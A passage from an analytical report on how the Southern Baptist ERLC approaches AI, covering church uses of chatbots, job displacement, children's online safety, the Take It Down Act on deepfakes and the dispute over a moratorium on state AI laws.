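The researchers' objection about Scripture may not hold as models improve. In 2023 Thacker told Chamberlain that systems like ChatGPT produced "at best entry level" material, which is no longer true. A better model could meet the objection if the researchers mean that the chatbot gets the Bible wrong, but no model could if they mean that interpretation takes faith.

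The ERLC's own doctrine offers a better reason, which the researchers do not use here. The ERLC holds that some human must always answer for a tool. A chatbot cannot answer for bad advice as a counsellor does, and the company behind it may never learn what it told the user. She would therefore have good reason to ask who is responsible before she starts.

### Helping a minister or replacing one

The researchers hold throughout that AI may "augment" what people do in church work but should not replace them. They reach different conclusions for different tasks.

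| Task | Advice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sermons | Best used only after the pastor has studied the passage | Preparation changes the preacher |
| Administration | Can be a great use | Much of it needs no personal contact |
| Translation | Useful for now, with a native speaker checking | The church lacks someone who speaks the language |
| Artwork | Sometimes acceptable if labelled, but human work is better | Members may lose a chance to serve |

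The test alone does not lead to these answers. The researchers welcome translation software, even though it replaces an interpreter just as surely as a machine-written sermon replaces a pastor's work. They seem to be asking whether the effort is valuable in itself. A pastor is supposed to be changed by struggling with a Bible passage, but not by struggling with a spreadsheet.

Even a flawless AI sermon would therefore fail the test. In Baptist Standard's *AI raises questions about what it means to be human*, Thacker conceded that ChatGPT may present the gospel, "but it is not preaching the gospel". The handbook's church planters had asked about AI sermons because they also hold other jobs and are short of time. Letting software do their paperwork might give them more time, which telling them to study harder does not.

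Two other concerns explain the conditions. The first is honesty, since an automated message should not pass for a note from the pastor. The second is that someone may lose a chance to serve, such as a young volunteer who would have learned from doing the office work. The researchers hope the church will eventually raise up a leader who speaks both languages, with translation software filling the gap until then.

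The advice on artwork is less satisfactory. The researchers acknowledge that AI systems were trained on many artists' work without permission, then ask churches to take "great care". A church with no artists of its own has a better excuse for using the software, but that excuse doesn't help the artists whose work was used to train it.

In a MinistryWatch survey of ministry executives, 27 percent used AI for vital functions and another 59 percent had experimented with it, according to The Alabama Baptist's *AI use growing among Christian ministry leaders, study shows*. Pastors were slower to adopt it. Waggoner (2026), in *Lifeway, SBC leaders respond to research findings with AI in Christian ministry*, reports a 2026 Lifeway Research study of US Protestant pastors in which 10 percent used AI regularly, 32 percent were experimenting with it, and 38 percent were avoiding or ignoring it. Among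 churchgoers, 61 percent were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity.

Others in the SBC were more enthusiastic about AI. Don Barger, who directs innovation and AI at its International Mission Board, argued that churches must follow people into the digital age, according to Brooks's *AI and missions* (2025).

Lifeway Christian Resources, the SBC's publishing arm, gathered pastors, professors and representatives of the SBC's institutions in April 2026 to write guidance for ministers. It published the guidance that June as the *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026). Thacker was again the principal drafter, which helps explain why the statement resembles the ERLC's earlier texts.

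The drafters called for more openness than the handbook did, telling ministers to discuss any use of AI with their staff and the wider church. They were also firmer about counselling, saying that AI should "never replace" it. That rule does not quite settle the case of the woman on the waiting list, because she could use a chatbot until her appointment without replacing the counsellor.

### When the job goes

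Article 7 of the 2019 Statement calls work part of God's plan and counts unpaid service as work. It asks churches to help care for people who lose their jobs, and to encourage employers and governments to invest in people's development. It also says people should not "move toward lives of pure leisure", even if AI made society rich enough to allow it. An income without work would therefore not be enough, though a displaced worker who volunteered would still have a vocation.

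The messengers complained in 2023 that developers often pursue profit and efficiency "at the grave cost of the dignity" of other people. That wording is hard to reconcile with the ERLC's doctrine that dignity is a status from God that nobody can remove. The messengers presumably meant that developers treat people as if they had no dignity.

In the handbook's workplace scenario, a business executive, a communications professional and a school principal all feel pressure to bring in more AI. The ERLC's researchers advise them to talk openly with employers, ask whether they should adopt a tool and not only whether they can, and object when efficiency takes priority over people. This is reasonable advice for people with jobs and some influence, but the scenario does not include anyone who has been laid off.

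Under the test for ministry, an employer should not use software that does everything its bookkeeper did, because the software replaces her. The researchers do not apply the test so strictly to business, and doing so would mean opposing a great deal of ordinary automation. They accept efficiency and profit as goods that people may pursue within limits.

According to the doctrine, losing her job does not change the bookkeeper's worth, and she may need to hear that. But this gives her employer no reason to keep her. A reason would have to come from love of neighbour, which the researchers put at the centre of their ethics. They do not explain what it requires of an employer, such as notice, retraining or a share of the savings.

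The test is also hard to apply when software takes over part of a job. If one bookkeeper with AI can do the work of three, the software has helped her and replaced two colleagues. Brookings' *The unexpected visionary* describes generative AI as mostly augmenting human work so far, with the greatest effects likely in law, business, finance and creative fields. It also warns of a threat to clerical jobs that have long employed women without degrees.

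In the ERLC's *2024 Public Policy Agenda*, Leatherwood and Daniel (2024) asked Congress for AI policies "ranging from work to warfare" that would affirm human dignity. *2025 Public Policy Agenda* (Leatherwood and Daniel, 2025) repeated the request in much the same words. Neither agenda's AI item names a bill, a retraining programme or a protection for workers, and the ERLC's policy brief on AI is just as general. The agency kept the same heading for AI in its 2026 agenda, according to Arkansas Baptist's *ERLC issues 2026 public policy agenda*.

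The ERLC could be specific about economic harm. In the 2025 agenda, Leatherwood and Daniel backed a named bill that would cap interest on payday loans at 36 percent a year, when the average was over 400 percent.

The US Catholic bishops also argue from human dignity, but they gave workers more prominence than the ERLC did. Archbishop Borys Gudziak devoted the bishops' 2025 Labor Day message to AI and the dignity of workers (Gudziak 2025, *Labor Day Statement 2025*). He stressed the need to protect workers' rights, according to the USCCB, the bishops' national conference. Six of its committee chairmen had written to Congress about AI that June.

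The ERLC may have said little about displaced workers partly because it draws its authority from the messengers' resolutions. The messengers passed a resolution against predatory payday lending in 2014, but they did not mention layoffs or retraining in their AI resolution. Staff who wanted to ask Congress to help displaced workers would have had little from the messengers to cite.

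## Children's safety and requests to government

### Two letters and two agendas

Leatherwood wrote to President Biden about AI in November 2021, ten months before the trustees elected him president of the ERLC. The National AI Initiative Act, a law to coordinate AI research and development across the federal government, had taken effect that January. Leatherwood asked Biden to "include and consult with faith leaders, including an evangelical representative" on the committees and boards doing this work (Quintanilla, 2021, *ERLC Urges President Biden to Allow Faith Leaders to Offer Input*).

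The bodies he had in mind included the Pentagon, the State Department and the White House's science and technology office, according to ChurchLeaders' *ERLC Issues Urgent Call to Biden Regarding Religious Liberty and Artificial Intelligence*. The White House office was gathering ideas for a "Bill of Rights for an Automated Society". This request was more definite than most of what followed, because Biden could have said yes or no to it. But Leatherwood asked for a say in the rules, and neither account mentions a rule he wanted.

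Leatherwood wrote to members of Congress in the summer of 2023, soon after the messengers adopted their AI resolution. He told them it was essential to "proactively assess and develop policy solutions" that affirmed human dignity. He enclosed *The Digital Public Square*, the book Thacker had edited, referred them to the 2019 Statement and offered the ERLC's help. He named no bill, rule or agency, and his most specific request was that they read the book.

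Article 11 of the Statement covers public policy. The signers affirmed that governments exist to protect people from harm, punish wrongdoing and uphold civil liberties. They wanted the public to help shape AI policy rather than leaving it to the technology's developers. They denied that anyone should use AI to violate human rights or give it the authority to govern, which they believed God had given to humans alone.

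A benefits agency would seem to hand over authority in the way the last point rules out if it let software refuse claims and no official could overrule the software. But the signers did not say how much human review would be enough, or who should check that it happened.

The last item in both the 2024 and 2025 policy agendas is about AI, and it names no bill, rule or enforcer. In the 2025 version, Leatherwood and Daniel promised to support "any policies that align with this call of human dignity and the common good". Elsewhere in that agenda, they opposed the SAFER Banking Act, which would help banks serve marijuana businesses, and backed the EQUAL Act, which would end the gap between federal sentences for crack and powder cocaine.

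The 2023 letter and both agendas quote the messengers' call to "proactively engage and shape" AI before it affects churches and communities. The 2019 Statement was meant to encourage nearly the same response from the church, Christianity Today reported at the time. The ERLC had therefore urged early action for about six years, but its requests to government on AI still did not specify what that action should be.

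### Older dangers online

The agendas listed protecting children online as a separate item under marriage and family. Leatherwood and Daniel wrote in 2024 that unsupervised internet access was harming children's mental health, learning and self-image. They wanted to keep children away from pornography and give parents more oversight. These problems are all older than ChatGPT, and the item doesn't mention chatbots or AI-generated images.

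It does name a bill, the Eyes on the Board Act. The bill would require schools to block social media and adopt screen-time policies to receive money from E-Rate, a federal programme that subsidises their internet access. Schools that didn't comply would risk losing the subsidy.

Of the four main measures that the ERLC supported on children online or sexual images, Congress wrote only one with AI in mind:

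| Measure | What it requires | Does it cover generative AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes on the Board Act (bill) | Schools that take E-Rate money must block social media | Only if a chatbot counts as social media |
| Texas House Bill 1181 (state law) | Websites must check users' ages if at least a third of their content is harmful to minors | AI images on pornographic sites, but probably not a general chatbot |
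| SCREEN Act (bill) | Pornographic websites across the country must check users' ages | Much the same as the Texas law |
| Take It Down Act (federal law) | Nobody may publish sexual images of people without their consent, and platforms must remove them | Yes, including deepfakes |

None of these measures would do much to help the teenager in the ERLC's handbook who had grown attached to a chatbot. He can use it at home, it is not a pornographic website, and nobody has published a picture of him. The ERLC's researchers had practical advice for his parents, but the agency made no equivalent request to Congress or a regulator.

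The ERLC was much more specific about pornography. The Texas law reached the Supreme Court in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, in which a trade association for the adult industry argued that age checks violated the First Amendment. The ERLC and two Texas Baptist conventions filed a brief supporting the state, arguing that states have a long-standing constitutional responsibility to protect minors from obscene material.

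The outcome depended largely on how closely the judges had to examine the law. "Strict scrutiny" would have required Texas to show that nothing less restrictive would work, while "intermediate scrutiny" required only that the law serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. In June 2025 the court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the age checks by six votes to three. According to the ERLC's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), 24 states with similar laws could keep enforcing them. The brief gave the justices a clear argument about a particular law, though nobody can tell whether it changed any of their minds.

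In April 2025 Leatherwood submitted a resolution asking the SBC to support a government ban on pornography, which it had never done before. Lumetta reports in *SBC mulls policy to seek U.S. pornography ban* that adopting the resolution would add the subject to the ERLC's advocacy in Washington. Leatherwood accepted that a complete ban would take time and suggested age checks in every state as an immediate step.

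Messengers approved a resolution based on his text in June, at the same meeting where they voted to keep the ERLC. The resolution's support for age-verification laws gave the agency fresh backing for the SCREEN Act, sponsored by Senator Mike Lee of Utah.

### Deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording of a person made or altered with AI. Sexual deepfakes brought the ERLC's work on pornography together with its work on AI. They also exposed a gap in the older approach of protecting children by controlling what they could see. A classmate can make a fake nude of a girl from an ordinary photograph, even if she has no phone or social media account and her school blocks websites.

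Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024. At the time, no federal law required platforms to remove intimate images when a victim asked, according to a letter from victims' groups in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Broad Coalition Urges Swift Passage of Sen. Cruz’s TAKE IT DOWN Act*. The House passed the bill 409 to 2 on 28 April 2025, and President Trump signed it on 19 May.

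The law makes it a federal crime to publish sexually explicit images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. Offenders face up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and up to three if the victim is a minor. Once someone reports an image, a platform has 48 hours to remove it. In Christianity Today's *Trump Signs Federal Law Criminalizing Revenge Porn, Deepfakes* (2025), Melania Trump, who had campaigned for the bill, said she looked to the Federal Trade Commission to help enforce it. Unlike the ERLC's own AI requests, the law set a rule and had an agency to enforce it.

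A survey by Thorn, a child-safety organisation, gave some evidence of need. One in eight young people knew a minor who had been targeted with deepfake pornography, or knew someone who had used the technology against a minor. Baptist Standard's *Advocates welcome signing of Take it Down Act into law* also reports the objections of the two Republicans who voted no. Thomas Massie called the bill "ripe for abuse", and Eric Burlison thought it duplicated state laws. Massie's worry is reasonable, since a platform with a two-day deadline may find it safer to delete a lawful picture than to investigate the complaint.

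When Trump signed the bill, the ERLC called pornography "a violent assault on the imago Dei". The phrase fits what the classmate did to the girl in the fake picture if it means treating her as though she had no worth.

The law protects her on the narrower ground that she did not consent. It does not cover adults who agree to appear in pornography, and by the same reasoning it would not cover a generated image that depicts no real person. The ERLC's description of pornography includes both. The Act gave the agency part of what it wanted, and the resolution on banning pornography called for the rest.

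The ERLC seems to have come to the bill late. Leatherwood and Daniel did not mention it in the 2025 agenda, which came out in January, seven months after Cruz and Klobuchar introduced the bill (Cockes, 2025, *ERLC releases 2025 public policy agenda*). In an item on human trafficking, they did call for laws to hold companies accountable for removing exploitative content, so they already accepted the principle behind the 48-hour rule.

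The earliest known support from anyone at the ERLC came from Thacker, in the Biblical Recorder's report on the House vote. He called the bill "a major step" towards protecting children and other victims, and hoped it would lead to more bipartisan work on digital policy. The paper listed his teaching posts before his ERLC fellowship, so this was not quite an official endorsement. The ERLC itself released its first known statement on the bill when Trump signed it. By contrast, the Danbury Institute, another conservative Christian policy group, had backed the bill since 2024.

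The ERLC may have supported the bill privately before then. The Senate committee did not name it as a supporter in 2024, but the committee named only some of the more than 60 organisations that supported the bill. Even so, the ERLC's public support came after a 409–2 vote, so it cannot have made much difference to whether the bill passed.

### The fight over state laws

Three days after Trump signed the Take It Down Act, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models and systems (quoted by PolitiFact). Senators later tied the ban to federal broadband money, so a state would have to stop enforcing its AI laws to get the funding.

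In a letter dated 23 June, the Logos & Sofia coalition (2025), a working group of faith leaders, asked congressional leaders to remove the provision. The signatories included an imam, the leaders of a Mormon women's group and Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals. They also wanted a strong federal framework, but one that left states free to try their own protections.

The National Association of Evangelicals also issued its own statement. It argued from the doctrine that the ERLC had been using since 2019, that people, "not machines", are made in the image of God, and called for removing the moratorium from the bill.

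The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE) warned in *Senate Must Reject AI Moratorium in Budget Bill* (2025) that the moratorium would end state efforts to stop people using AI for sexual exploitation. Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee proposed a compromise that would have spared some state laws, but only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The privacy group EPIC (2025) replied that states arguably still could not enforce laws against AI-generated child abuse material. The Senate then voted to remove the moratorium, and Trump signed the bill without it on 4 July, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *No state AI law moratorium in One Big Beautiful Bill Act*.

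There is no sign that the ERLC took a public position on the moratorium. It did lobby on other parts of the bill, seeking a larger child tax credit, a refundable adoption credit, a wider deduction for charitable gifts and, above all, the removal of federal money from Planned Parenthood. It brought pastors to Washington to press for these provisions. In its report for the year, the ERLC covered that campaign at length and praised the Take It Down Act in the section on AI, but it did not mention the moratorium in the policy chapter.

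The ERLC did not sign the faith leaders' letter, but that is not evidence of whether it agreed with the letter. The signers all belonged to one coalition, and a group outside it might have agreed with every word. The ERLC also says that much of its policy work happens behind the scenes, so staff may have raised the matter in private. The agency may have stayed silent publicly because it badly wanted the rest of the bill to pass, but this is a guess, and it could have objected to one provision without opposing the whole bill.

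The ERLC had arguments it could have used for the NAE's position. It had just told the Supreme Court that states have a responsibility to protect children online, and the 2019 Statement supported giving the public a say in AI policy. But neither these arguments nor the doctrine of the image of God settles the question. The NAE's position also depends on believing that states will protect people better, or sooner, than Congress would with a single national law. A Southern Baptist could accept the doctrine and still disagree about whether states would do so.

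### Were the requests too general?

In its agenda, the ERLC opposes a marijuana banking bill by name, but on AI it says that policy should affirm human dignity. Either vote on the moratorium in June 2025 would have been consistent with that agenda. A member of Congress could have supported the moratorium in the belief that national rules would protect dignity better than fifty sets of state rules, or opposed it because states were already protecting children.

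There is a good case for stating principles first, at least in the early years. When Leatherwood wrote to Congress in 2023, ChatGPT was less than a year old, and a detailed proposal might soon have been out of date. Members of Congress were hearing from companies about the technology's benefits, so a church body could reasonably think its job was to remind them what the rules were for. General principles also suit a convention whose churches may agree about human worth but disagree about regulation.

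That case was much weaker by 2025. Principles are useful to a lawmaker if the people who hold them will say how they apply to an actual vote. The Take It Down Act had been before Congress since June 2024, but the ERLC publicly backed it only around the time it passed. The moratorium was a yes-or-no question, and the ERLC apparently said nothing about it in public.

The ERLC's need for a mandate from the messengers does not fully explain this either. In 2024, Leatherwood and Daniel cited only one resolution in support of the Eyes on the Board Act. It was about educating children and dated from 2005, when social media was new. If that resolution could justify supporting a bill about social media in schools, the 2023 resolution could have justified supporting a bill on deepfakes. When Leatherwood wanted a stronger mandate on pornography, he drafted a resolution and submitted it himself, and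 he could have tried the same with chatbots and children.

The question of state laws came up again in December 2025, when Trump announced an executive order to restrict state regulation of AI (Adams, *As Washington Looks for Way to Pass AI Regulation Moratorium*, 2025). In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override some state AI laws as part of a plan that also covered child protection (National Governors Association, *In Summary*).

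The ERLC's 2026 agenda, its first after Leatherwood left, kept the items on AI and on protecting children online and added one on banning pornography. In the highlights that Arkansas Baptist published, the item on children had moved from the heading of marriage and family to that of human dignity, which also included AI.
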